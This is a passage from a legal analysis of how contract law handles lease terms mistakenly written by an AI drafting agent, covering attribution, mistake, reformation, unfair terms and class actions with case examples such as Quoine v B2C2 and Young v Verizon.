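- An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can avoid its effect if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it.

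Neither rule fits the faulty leases well. The error arose in the lessor's system before the lease went out, and a lessee who overlooked the quarterly clause did not enter anything incorrectly. Under section 10, the parties' contract and general law, including the law of mistake, govern other errors.

### A chatbot's statement in Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages for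 negligent misrepresentation, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is weak authority for a dispute over a contract term because it comes from a tribunal rather than a court and concerns a statement made before the purchase. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but, as Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* explains, never gave the tribunal a copy. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The tribunal saw no difference between a chatbot's statement and one on a static page.

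That reasoning could still help some overcharged lessees. If the lessor's website or sales assistant quoted an increase of "3% a year", the quote is the lessor's statement whether a person or a program produced it. A lessee could use it as evidence of the agreed rent or, in some cases, as the basis for a misrepresentation claim.

### Escaping an unexpected output under Article 8

Article 8 of the Model Law limits the risk that Article 7 places on the user. UNCITRAL made it optional, because existing rules on mistake may be enough and a special rule could interfere with them. Where a country adopts it, the other party cannot rely on an output if both of these conditions hold:

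- The user could not reasonably have expected the output.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The guide confirms that Article 8 can apply to a single term as well as to a whole contract. Article 8 covers both programming errors and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. The parties can agree to a different rule. Article 8 does not specify who has to prove the two conditions, so that would depend on each country's ordinary rules of evidence.

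### Quoine v B2C2

No court has applied Article 8, but in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a party "knew" about contracts that only computers had made. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's trading software sold about 309 units of the cryptocurrency ether on Quoine's exchange for about 3,093 bitcoin, in 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

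Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program placed most of the orders on Quoine's market, so the list of open orders gradually emptied. Quoine's system then treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software offered ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin when it found too few orders to work from, and its offers were now the cheapest left. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

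Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore common law, a mistake can make a contract void only if it concerns a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of it. Four of the five judges rejected Quoine's argument because, in their view, the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades. Both sides' programs had produced the price as their designers intended.

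The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case the customers' mistake did count. No person at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. Because the software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the judges looked at the knowledge of its programmer, Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether the aim was to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen set the price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 from unusual market conditions. The majority accepted this finding, and the trades stood.

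The relevant period ran from the programming of the software until the contracts were made. The majority included the time after programming because someone might discover a mistake then and leave the program running to profit from it. What Boonen realised the next morning did not count because the contracts had already been made.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. Mance agreed that the mistake did not make the trades void at common law, but would have allowed Quoine to cancel them in equity, a more flexible set of rules based on fairness. The test would be what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", and Mance thought this showed that the error was obvious. Reversing the trades would not have harmed any third party. The majority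 thought Mance's test artificial, because the parties had chosen a way of trading in which nobody could check the price before a trade went through.

| Rule | Knowledge required of the other party | Further condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore common law | Actual knowledge of the mistake | The mistake is about a fundamental term | The contract is void |
| Singapore equity | The party knew or should have known | The party acted unconscionably | The mistaken party can cancel |
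| Mance's dissent | The party would have recognised the mistake if it had known of the transaction | Cancelling is fair to the parties and to others | The mistaken party can cancel |
| Article 8 | The party knew or should have known that the user did not expect the output | The user could not reasonably have expected it | The party cannot rely on the output |

English law may be less favourable to the mistaken party than Singapore law. The majority noted that English authorities, on balance, seem not to recognise a separate equitable power to set aside a contract for one party's mistake.

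### Knowledge when a language model wrote the term

The majority's approach is harder to apply to a drafting agent, because no programmer decided that some leases should have quarterly increases. The developer knows that its model sometimes makes errors but knows nothing about the lessor's rents. The vendor may know which clauses tend to contain errors. The employee who wrote the instructions knows the intended rent but may never see the leases.

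UNCITRAL considered a rule for such cases. One suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because the legal requirements and the facts can vary widely.

The Singapore ruling extends most naturally to the knowledge of whoever instructs and runs the agent for the deployer. The majority treated the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as relevant, and said that a programmer need not foresee the exact details of a mistake if they knew of that type of mistake. The type must be narrower than AI errors in general, because otherwise every business that uses a language model would "know" of every mistake in its contracts. A report that the agent is writing "quarter" for "year" in rent clauses would be specific enough.

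The problem is also smaller in the lease example than in the cryptocurrency case. Most of the lessees are people, or businesses whose staff read and sign the lease, so a court can look for evidence of what they knew in the usual records, such as emails, quotes and notes of calls.

### The 300 leases with no increase

The lessor would like to escape the 300 leases that omit the increase. Attribution does not help it, because the omission counts as the lessor's own act. Under Article 8, the lessor would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the omission and that the lessee knew or should have known this.

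The lessee could dispute the first point by showing that the vendor had warned of missing clauses and recommended a review of every draft. The guide treats information about the system as relevant, though not necessarily decisive. It also reports a view from the drafting process that an output is unexpected only if the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. The missing increase is worth only 2.9% of the total rent the lease should bring in, so a lessor might well have signed without it.

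Proving what the lessee knew will often be harder. Unlike a price 250 times the market rate, a flat rent over three years is not suspicious in itself, so the lessor needs evidence that the lessee had seen the 3% increase before signing. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a 1939 English case, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The buyer could not hold them to it, because the earlier negotiations and the custom of the trade made the mistake plain. A lessee who had negotiated a 3% increase by email and then received a lease without one would be in a similar position to that buyer, but a lessee who saw only the finished lease would not.

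The answer can therefore differ from one lessee to the next, even though the defect is the same. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), an online shop had mistakenly priced printers worth S$3,854 at S$66. The Singapore courts examined what each buyer who sued had known and refused to enforce their orders. Examining what each of 300 lessees knew, with about $1,091 at stake on each lease, could easily cost the lessor more than it would recover.

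Even a successful argument under Article 8 would not clearly give the lessor its 3%. The article prevents the lessee from relying on the faulty output, but it does not add a missing clause to the lease. The lessor would need reformation for that, in which a court corrects the document to match what the parties actually agreed.

### The 1,200 leases with quarterly increases

Article 8 does not help the overcharged lessees. It protects the party whose system produced the unexpected output, and in these leases that party is the lessor, which gains from the error. The lessees also signed the leases, and a signature generally binds people to terms they have not read. To recover the overcharge, they need to rely on other law, such as reformation, rescission or consumer protection law.

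The position changes if a lessee used its own AI agent to review and accept the lease. Article 7 then attributes the agent's acceptance to the lessee. However, Article 8 would stop the lessor from relying on that acceptance if the lessee could not reasonably have expected its agent to accept quarterly increases, and the lessor knew or should have known this. A lessor that had already discovered the error pattern would find it difficult to deny such knowledge.

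The rules on attribution also help lessees somewhat. The lessor cannot answer a claim by blaming its software, and under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system does not excuse a party from complying with the law.

### Enforcing the term after finding the pattern

The lessor's legal position worsens once it has confirmed the error pattern, most clearly for new leases. If the lessor leaves the agent running after a sample shows that about 10% of its leases have the wrong clause, it can no longer say that the error is unexpected, so it would probably lose any protection under Article 8 for later leases. If it keeps the agent running to profit from the quarterly clause, it resembles the person the Singapore majority had in mind, who learns of a mistake and lets the program continue. Lessees who sign after that point would have a much better argument that the lessor knew of their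 mistake.

One department of a large business may have the information while another runs the agent. Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, an organisation's knowledge counts for a transaction once it reaches the individual conducting that transaction, or once it would have done so if the organisation had exercised due diligence. When software handles the whole transaction, there may be no such individual. A court would probably then ask when the findings should have reached whoever runs the agent. If an audit team finds the error in March and does not tell the leasing team until September, the lessor may not be able to claim that it was unaware of the error for those six months.

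For leases signed before the discovery, the lessor's later knowledge could not create a mistake defence under the majority's approach in Singapore, because the defence depends on what the lessor knew when the contract was made. Mance would have given more weight to what happened afterwards, reasoning that keeping a windfall from an obvious error can itself be unconscionable.

How the lessor enforces those leases can still count against it. Section 1-304 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires good faith in performing and enforcing a contract, which includes being honest and following reasonable standards of fair dealing. Courts are usually reluctant to use this duty to override an express term, so the lessor could reply that it is only charging the rent in the lease. That reply is weaker when the lessor's own records show an annual increase. The lessor's position would be worse if it told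 a lessee who questioned a bill that the parties had agreed to quarterly increases, because it would know the statement was false.

Only about a tenth of the overcharge falls in a lease's first year, so most of it may still be uncollected when the error is discovered. A lessor that kept billing under the quarterly clause would collect the rest knowing that it exceeded the agreed rent.

The lessor would also struggle to enforce the quarterly clause in 1,200 leases while seeking to correct the 300 that omit the increase. To correct those 300, it has to prove that it offered a 3% annual increase and that its agent left it out. The other 1,200 lessees could use the same deal records, logs and witness statements to show that their leases contain an error too.

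## Correcting, cancelling or reinterpreting the affected agreements

The 1,500 faulty leases remain in force as written until the parties change them or a court intervenes. A court can interpret a lease to mean what the parties obviously intended, rewrite the faulty clause, cancel the whole contract or refuse to enforce an unfair term. A lessee who has overpaid usually needs one of these remedies before claiming a refund, but only some of them allow one ruling to settle many leases.

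Most of the US rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. It summarises case law, and courts often follow it, but a section binds a state's courts only once they adopt it. A party seeking a remedy generally has to prove the facts that justify it.

| Remedy | What the party must show | Result | Can one ruling cover many leases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by interpretation | An obvious mistake with an obvious correction | The lease applies as corrected from the start | Yes, if the wording and background are the same |
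| Reading against the drafter | More than one reasonable meaning | The meaning that favours the other side | Yes, if the wording is the same |
| Reformation | An earlier agreement that the document fails to record | The court rewrites the term | Only if the same evidence proves each agreement |
| Rescission | A serious mistake whose risk the party did not bear | The lease ends and each side returns what it received | Rarely |
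| Refund | A payment that the lease, once corrected, did not require | The lessee gets the excess back | It depends on the remedy that corrected the lease |
| Striking out an unfair term | Unfairness under the relevant statute or case law | The court removes or limits the term | Often, for standard consumer terms |

### Correcting an obvious slip

Interpretation is the least disruptive remedy because the court only decides what the contract meant from the start. Under the official comments to section 202 of the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, courts may correct clerical errors and supply or disregard words so that a term fits its context.

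The English test comes from the House of Lords decision in *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd* (2009). Persimmon, a housebuilder, had agreed to pay Chartbrook a minimum price for a London site plus an extra sum linked to the price of the flats. By ordinary grammar, the formula for the extra sum gave £4,484,862, but the Lords accepted Persimmon's reading, which gave £897,051. Under the literal reading, Persimmon would have owed the extra payment on every flat that sold for more than £53,438, although the parties expected a typical flat to sell for about £200,000.

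Under Lord Hoffmann's test, a court can correct the wording if it is clear that something has gone wrong with the language and clear what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to mean. There is no limit on how many words it can change. A term that merely favours one side does not meet this test, because that side may have given up something else in return. Results are hard to predict. Three of the four judges who heard the case earlier had accepted the literal reading.

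The quarterly clause would probably fail this test. Rent that rises 3% a quarter is expensive but not irrational, and nothing else in a typical lease contradicts it. The result could be different if a lease has a payment schedule that lists $1,030 for months 13 to 24, because courts read a document as a whole and section 203 of the Restatement gives exact terms more weight than general language. Because the agent's errors vary, perhaps only some of the 1,200 leases contain such a schedule or a heading such as "Annual increase".

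The 300 leases with no increase are harder to correct by interpretation. A flat rent looks deliberate, and even if a lease contained a stray reference to "the annual increase", a reader could not work out from it that the rate was 3%.

English courts cannot use the parties' negotiations to interpret a contract, a rule the Lords reaffirmed in Chartbrook. They can use them in a claim for rectification, the English name for reformation. An email in which the parties agreed to "3% a year" could therefore decide a rectification claim but be inadmissible when the court interprets the lease. The Restatement allows such evidence more readily. In one of its examples, a contract pays a builder by the square yard of concrete surface in a bridge deck. If the estimates show that both sides meant only the top surface, a court should count only that. Many US courts, however, consider negotiations only when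 the wording is ambiguous.

The parties' behaviour after signing also counts. Section 202 gives great weight to repeated performance that the other side understood and accepted without objection. A lessor that charged annual increases despite a quarterly clause has created good evidence for the annual reading. If the lessor instead charged quarterly increases and the lessee paid them for a year without complaint, the lessor can argue that the parties agreed to quarterly increases. The lessee can reply that it paid by mistake, a possibility the official comments recognise.

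### Doubtful wording and standard terms

When a term has more than one reasonable meaning, courts applying section 206 generally prefer the meaning that is worse for the party who supplied the words. The rule would help a lessee whose lease raises the rent "3% each period", but not one whose lease clearly raises it 3% a quarter.

Uncertainty about what a term means can hurt the party who sues. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a federal judge in New York considered whether "chicken" in an export contract included old stewing birds. The evidence was mixed, and the buyer lost because it had the burden of proving that the word meant only young birds.

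Under section 211(2), a court should, wherever reasonable, interpret a standardised agreement alike for everyone in a similar position, regardless of what each person knew or understood. If a court read "3% each period" as an annual increase in one lease, the same reading should apply to every lessee in a similar position whose lease uses those words, including one who noticed the ambiguity before signing.

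This is the nearest that ordinary contract law comes to resolving an error pattern in one step, but it governs only what the words mean, so it does not entitle the 1,200 overcharged lessees to the wording of the 10,500 correct leases. A lessor could also argue that an agent that writes each lease afresh does not produce standard terms. The lessees' best reply is the point in the comments that customers sign unread forms because they trust that others in their position are accepting similar terms. Bagchi (2013) argues in *Parallel Contract* that existing law deals inadequately with one party that makes a series of contracts with many similar people. AI drafting makes that gap more visible.

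Section 211(3) goes further and removes a term if the party relying on it had reason to believe that the other would not have signed had they known of it. A court can infer this from the negotiations, or from the term itself if it is bizarre or undermines something the parties expressly agreed. An overcharged lessee with a signed term sheet for annual increases has a reasonable argument under this rule. However, Zacks (2016), in *The Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 211*, finds that courts rarely cite the section in disputes over standard contracts and calls it a disappointment. The American Law Institute's newer Restatement on consumer contracts is not much more protective. According to McCoy (2025), its final version generally lets fine print bind unsuspecting consumers, although they can challenge any term as unconscionable.

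### The pari passu clause

One court's reading of copied wording can affect many contracts. Sovereign bonds, which governments issue to borrow money, are an example. Many contain a pari passu clause, under which the bond ranks equally with the government's other debts. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the clause concerned only the legal ranking of the debts or also required the government to pay them equally.

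Argentina defaulted in 2001 and later exchanged most of its old bonds for new ones worth less. Some investors, including NML Capital, refused the exchange and sued. Argentina's version of the clause had a second sentence about its "payment obligations". On 26 October 2012, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that this sentence barred Argentina from paying its other bonds without also paying the old ones (Clifford Chance, *Sovereign pari passu clauses*, 2017). About $1.33 billion was in dispute, according to FindLaw's *2nd Circuit*.

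The order affected investors who were not party to NML's contract. It applied to everyone involved in processing payments on the new bonds (*The Vultures vs. The Delinquent Sovereign*, 2017). After the Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in 2014, Argentina could not pay current interest to the more than 90% of creditors who had accepted the exchange unless it also paid the others in full (Clifford Chance, *Sovereign debt restructuring*, 2014).

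Other governments had reason to worry because similar clauses were widely used. In August 2013, the Second Circuit called the case exceptional and said its decision did not control all pari passu clauses, in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Don't Cry for Me Argentine Bondholders*. By 2017, Clifford Chance thought that a government would breach the clause only if it did more than leave a bond unpaid, such as subordinating the bond in substance.

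Lawyers had been warned about the clause years earlier, when a Belgian court interpreted it similarly in a case against Peru. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, a book by Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott, reports that drafters made no attempt to clarify the wording in more than 90% of the contracts issued afterwards. Most practitioners who worked with the clause could not coherently explain its purpose, according to a review in Jotwell. Gulati and Scott mainly blame the economics of large law firms, which need a high volume of deals and so have little incentive to rethink old forms. In *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting*, Adams disputes both their explanation and their proposed solution.

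A drafting agent could make such persistence worse. If it retrieves clauses from old contracts, it will keep reproducing wording that a court has interpreted in an unwelcome way until someone edits the clause library. A ruling on one clause would influence disputes over every existing lease with the same words, but a judge could limit the ruling to the facts of the case, as the Second Circuit did.

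### Reformation for a shared mistake

Reformation suits most of the faulty leases better, because their text fails to record the deal. Under section 155 of the Restatement, a court can rewrite a document that fails to express the parties' agreement because both were mistaken about its contents. US courts require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil claim. In New York, the party seeking reformation must show exactly what the two sides had agreed, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Reformation of contract based on mutual mistake* explains.

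The closest precedent for an error that affects thousands of people is the Seventh Circuit's *Young v. Verizon's Bell Atlantic Cash Balance Plan* (2010). In 1996, Bell Atlantic, which later became part of Verizon, replaced its pension plan and converted each employee's old benefit into an opening balance by multiplying it by a "transition factor". An in-house lawyer rearranged the formula but forgot to delete a phrase from the previous draft, so the final text applied the factor twice. Cynthia Young's opening balance was $240,127 under the intended formula and would have been $638,498 under the written one. She sued on behalf of about 14,000 pensioners, with $1.67 billion at stake, according to the ABA Journal's *7th Circuit Allows Fix of In-House Lawyer's $1.67B Scrivener's Error*.

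The court corrected the plan for the whole class. It required objective evidence that did not depend on an interested party's word. Successive drafts showed how the phrase had remained in the plan. A brochure sent to employees showed the factor applied once, and personal statements used the same formula. The company had always paid on that basis, and nobody had complained before Young. For a drafting agent, the equivalent evidence would be the saved instructions, deal data and raw output for each lease.

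The lessor could not expect such a simple result, because its 1,500 leases are separate contracts. The pensioners all had rights under a single plan, so the court had only one document to correct. Verizon could also point to years of payments under the intended formula, evidence that a lessor would lack if it had billed from the faulty text.

People who benefit from an error may resist its correction even when it looks like a typing mistake. According to SGR Law, the New York developer Extell argued that a closing deadline in its condominium documents was a drafting error. Purchasers wanted to cancel and recover their deposits because Extell had missed the deadline, and the state's Attorney General ruled in their favour.

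### When only one side was mistaken

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC v. ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund* (2013) concerned a drafting error that a junior lawyer copied from one agreement into two more. An investment adviser, ASB, and a property company, Scion, had agreed by email how to share the profits of student housing projects. The lawyer put part of the formula in the wrong place, so that Scion would receive a bonus before the investors recovered their capital. On one loss-making project, Scion claimed $1.83 million, although it would have received only $347,792 without the misplaced bonus.

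One of Scion's founders had noticed the error and kept quiet. The court upheld the correction of all three agreements because Delaware law allows reformation when one party is mistaken and the other knows it but stays silent. The earlier emails proved what the two sides had agreed.

ASB's president may not have read the agreements, but this did not prevent reformation. The court adopted section 157 of the Restatement, under which carelessness does not bar reformation unless it amounts to a failure to act in good faith and deal fairly. A lessor that never read the 300 leases that omitted its increase clause could therefore ask a court to correct them. It would have a weaker case for leases signed after it learned that the agent was omitting the clause.

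A lessee who had agreed to 3% would struggle to resist reformation in Delaware. If the lessee overlooked the omission, both sides were mistaken, and if the lessee noticed it and said nothing, the knowing-silence rule applies. The lessee's best defence is that the parties never agreed on 3%.

### The English test for rectification

*FSHC Group Holdings v GLAS Trust* (2019) sets the English test for rectifying a contract because of a shared mistake. According to vLex's *Court Of Appeal Clarifies Test For Rectifying Terms Of Written Contract* (2019), the document must fail to reflect either an earlier concluded contract or an intention that both parties shared. Courts judge the terms of an earlier contract objectively. For a shared intention, they ask what each party actually intended and whether the parties had communicated that intention to each other. CMS's *Court of Appeal lays down new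 test for rectification of contracts* explains that the court departed from Lord Hoffmann's view in *Chartbrook* that shared intention should also be judged objectively.

FSHC signed two deeds in 2016 to provide security missing from a 2012 transaction (Mondaq's *Fshc Group Holdings Ltd v Glas Trust Corporation Ltd*). The deeds also imposed wider obligations that neither side had intended, and the courts removed them.

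Under this test, it matters whether a term sheet is a binding contract. If it is, a court can interpret its standard wording once and apply that reading to every lessee who signed it. But many term sheets are expressly non-binding, and the lessor would then have to prove what each lessee actually intended. A lessee's signature on a sheet that reads "3% a year" would be good evidence of that. JD Supra's *Rectification revisited* predicts that the subjective test will make claims harder to prove and detailed negotiation records more valuable.

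### Rescission

Rescission undoes the contract. To justify it under section 152 of the Restatement, a shared mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and materially affect the exchange. If only one party was mistaken, section 153 also requires that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it. The overcharged lessees could rely on the lessor having caused their mistake, because its agent wrote the faulty clause.

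Section 154 denies relief to a party who bears the risk of the mistake. A party bears that risk if it knows its information is limited and goes ahead anyway. The American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017) reports that Nevada's highest court applied this rule to a developer who sought to cancel a multimillion-dollar land purchase. The rule could also bar relief for a lessor that knew its agent made mistakes and signed the drafts without reading them. In Delaware, failing to read a contract also prevents a party from rescinding it, but not from seeking reformation.

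Rescission is rarely worthwhile here. An overcharged lessee would have to return the equipment and pay for its use, when it only wants the correct rent. An undercharged lessor would end a three-year lease over a shortfall of $1,090.80.

### Refunds of overpayments

Courts order restitution, the return of a benefit, when someone mistakenly pays money that was not due. The higher rent is due while the quarterly clause stands, so the lessee normally has to get the lease corrected before seeking restitution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 216. Reformation* similarly describes reformation as almost always a preliminary to another remedy.

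In many US states, a person who pays a demand with full knowledge of the facts cannot recover the money. This rule could hurt a lessee who noticed the extra $30 in month four and paid it without protest. A lessee who never checked the bill is in a better position. The lessor can avoid this problem by refunding everyone.

The amount owed depends on when the error is discovered. If each of the 1,200 leases is exactly a year old, the lessor owes only the first-year overcharge of $661,056. The remaining $5,921,292 is rent it has not yet billed.

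### Striking out an unfair term

In the United States, section 2A-108 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a court refuse to enforce an unconscionable lease term or limit its effect. Courts usually look for both an unfair process, such as a hidden term, and an unfair result. Quarterly increases raise the rent by 12.6% a year, which is high but may not be shocking enough to count as unconscionable, especially in a lease between businesses. A court that did find the clause unconscionable could limit it to one increase a year.

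EU law gives consumers more protection. Under Directive 93/13, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Courts cannot normally review the fairness of the main price if the wording is clear. But in *Invitel* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that this limit does not apply to a mechanism for changing prices. It also held that national law may extend a finding of unfairness to every consumer whose contract contains the same standard term, including those who had not sued.

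In *Banco Español de Crédito*, also decided in 2012, the court held that national judges must disregard an unfair term rather than rewrite it. If the term were found unfair, a consumer lessee would pay a flat $1,000 a month, and the lessor would lose even the annual increase that the parties had agreed.

### Sorting the leases

The lessor can sort its leases by the available evidence and by who gains from the error. Suppose that in both groups of faulty leases, 60% of lessees signed identical term sheets for annual increases of 3%. Another 30% negotiated individually, and 10% left no record of any earlier agreement.

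| Evidence of the agreed rent | Leases with quarterly increases | Overcharge over three years | Leases with no increase | Shortfall over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical signed term sheet | 720 | $3,949,409 | 180 | $196,344 |
| Individual negotiation | 360 | $1,974,704 | 90 | $98,172 |
| No record | 120 | $658,235 | 30 | $32,724 |
| Total | 1,200 | $6,582,348 | 300 | $327,240 |

Reformation can work for large numbers of leases with identical term sheets. The same form and the same account of the agent's failure would prove most of each case, as the common brochure did in *Young*. The court would still have to consider whether any lessee negotiated a change after signing the sheet.

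Someone has to read the emails and call notes for each individually negotiated lease. Some lessees may have bargained for a flat rent, perhaps in return for a larger deposit, and their leases need no correction.

If there is no record, a court has nothing to use as the corrected text. The lessor's pricing policy shows what the lessor intended but not what the lessee agreed to. An overcharged lessee in this group would have to rely instead on interpretation, section 211(3), unfair-terms law or any annual rate the lessor advertised.

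A party can give up its own contractual rights. A lessor willing to correct an overcharge can therefore charge all 1,200 lessees the lower rent without their consent or a court order, however strong or weak the evidence. Under section 2A-208 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a party can sometimes withdraw a waiver of future performance by giving reasonable notice, so a signed amendment is safer for the lessee.

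The lessor cannot raise the rent in the 300 leases without each lessee's consent or a court order changing the lease. In *Young*, the trial court found that the plan's administrator had abused its discretion by ignoring the mistaken words, and the company had to ask the court to change them. The 30 leases with no record involve $32,724 in total, so giving up that money would probably be cheaper than a lawsuit.

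### Assigned, pledged and completed leases

Lessors often sell their leases to banks or pledge them as security for loans. Under Section 155, a court cannot reform a lease to the extent that doing so would unfairly affect third parties such as good-faith purchasers for value. Suppose a bank bought 400 of the leases with quarterly increases and based its price on the written rents. Correcting those leases would take away $2,194,116 of the rent the bank paid for.

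Under section 9-404 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that buys the leases generally takes them subject to the lessee's defences. But equipment leases often contain a promise to pay any buyer in full regardless of disputes with the lessor. Section 9-403 enforces that promise, subject to consumer protection law, if the buyer paid value in good faith and had no notice of the problem. The lessee may then have to pay the bank the quarterly increases and recover the money from the lessor. A bank that received the signed term sheets with the leases would find it harder to claim that it had no notice.

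Who reformation could harm also depends on the direction of the error. A bank that bought a lease with no increase paid for flat rent, so reformation would take nothing from it. Reformation could harm a business that took over the lease from the original lessee and relied on the flat rent in the text.

A sale or pledge also limits the lessor's freedom to waive the overcharge. Under section 9-405, a good-faith amendment can bind the bank, particularly for rent that the lessor has not yet earned by performance, but the sale or loan agreement may treat the amendment as a breach. The lessor should therefore ask for the bank's consent first.

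When a lease has ended, the lessor has no future rent to waive and rescission is usually pointless, but reformation can still support a refund. Young retired in 1997 and the company replaced the plan by 1998, yet the courts corrected the old plan's text more than a decade later. An overcharged lessee who completed all three years would claim the full $5,485.29, unless it had signed a release when it returned the equipment.

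A lessor should check a lease before renewing it, because renewal forms often confirm all the existing terms. In the Scion case, ASB had signed such a confirmation but kept its claim because it had not known of the error. If the lessor learns about the missing increase and then confirms the lease unchanged, it may lose the right to have that lease corrected.

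## Bringing contract claims together in a class action

A lessee who paid the quarterly increases for all three years would sue for $5,485.29. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyer, even if it wins. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, $5,485.29 would pay for less than 14 hours of a lawyer's time. Reformation also requires clear and convincing evidence. If an expert charged $100,000 to explain the drafting agent's logs, the fee would be 18 times one lessee's loss, but split among 1,200 lessees it would be $83 each. Almost nobody would sue alone after one year, when the overcharge is $550.88.

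A negative-value claim costs more to bring than it can recover. Class actions make such claims worth bringing because the lawyers usually take their fee from what the whole class recovers. If the fee were 30%, a lessee with a full three-year claim would keep about $3,840. An arbitration clause in the lease can rule out a class action.

### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. The plaintiffs first sue in their own names and then ask the judge to certify a class, which lets the case go forward on behalf of everyone in it. Rule 23(a) sets four requirements for every class, and Rule 23(b)(3) adds predominance and superiority for most claims for money. The plaintiffs have to prove each requirement with evidence.

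| Requirement | Meaning | In the lease example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerosity | Too many people to join as individual parties | 1,200 lessees are easily enough |
| Commonality | At least one important question has the same answer for everyone | Did the standard term sheet provide for annual increases? |
| Typicality | The named plaintiff's claim rests on the same grounds as the others' | A lessee who signed the term sheet is typical of others who signed it, but not of one who negotiated by phone |
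| Adequacy | The named plaintiff and the lawyers can represent the class without a conflict of interest | A lessee whose lease omits the increase gains from the error and could not represent the overcharged lessees |
| Predominance | Common questions outweigh individual ones | The main dispute, because the evidence of the agreed rent differs |
| Superiority | A class action is better than the alternatives | The lessor may argue that its own refund programme is faster |

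Once the judge certifies a class under Rule 23(b)(3), its members receive notice and can opt out. Those who stay in are bound by the result even if they lose, and the judge must approve any settlement. Either side can ask the appeals court to review the certification decision immediately. Defendants almost always settle after a class is certified, according to Kroger's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), in which the grocery company asks the Supreme Court to undo the certification of a class of its customers.

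The lessees' lawyers also have to choose a court. Contract claims arise under state law, but the Class Action Fairness Act generally lets a federal court hear them if the class has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is at stake, and at least one member comes from a different state than the defendant. The three-year overcharge on all 1,200 leases is $6,582,348, which meets the dollar requirement. A class limited to the 720 lessees who signed identical term sheets would claim only $3,949,409, so it would normally have to sue in state court. Many states have class action rules modelled on Rule 23, though their courts do not always apply them the same way.

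### Common and individual questions when AI writes the terms

An AI system can make a class action easier when it replaces many human decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million current and former female employees alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. Local managers had wide discretion over these decisions, and five of the nine Supreme Court justices found no common question because nothing connected the reasons for millions of separate choices. If one program had made all those choices, the women could have tested it for bias and questioned the company's decision to use it. Similarly, when one drafting agent replaces 200 sales staff who prepared leases, the lessees can investigate a single source of mistakes together.

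But AI makes claims harder to combine when it replaces something uniform, such as a printed form or a web page that every customer read. If a sales chatbot answers questions in its own words and the lessees' claim depends on what it told them, a court may have to read every conversation. Human sales staff would have created the same difficulty, so a chatbot that replaces them doesn't make the claims harder to combine.

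Differences in wording matter only if they affect something the lessees have to prove. The 1,200 quarterly clauses might use a dozen different phrases, but if each one raises the rent 3% every three months, the overcharge is the same. The differences would matter if some phrases could also mean an annual increase, because a court could correct those leases by interpretation and might not need to consider what the parties agreed in negotiations.

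Human review can reintroduce individual questions. In antitrust suits over RealPage's rent-setting software, defendants argued that the software only made recommendations and that each landlord decided which to accept. A lessor whose branch staff edited the drafts could make a similar argument. The saved output would help answer that argument by showing whether the quarterly clause was there before anyone edited the lease.

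The legal theory also affects whether a class action is possible. Some laws make the use of a tool unlawful whatever result it produces. Illinois's biometric privacy act, for example, lets people sue a company that collected their fingerprints or face scans without proper consent, and they need not show what the company's software did with the data. Ordinary contract law has no equivalent for drafting agents, so a lessee has no claim if an untested agent happens to write a correct lease. Proposals to make developers liable would help class actions, since a developer's conduct is the same for everyone the system affects.

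### Clippinger v. State Farm

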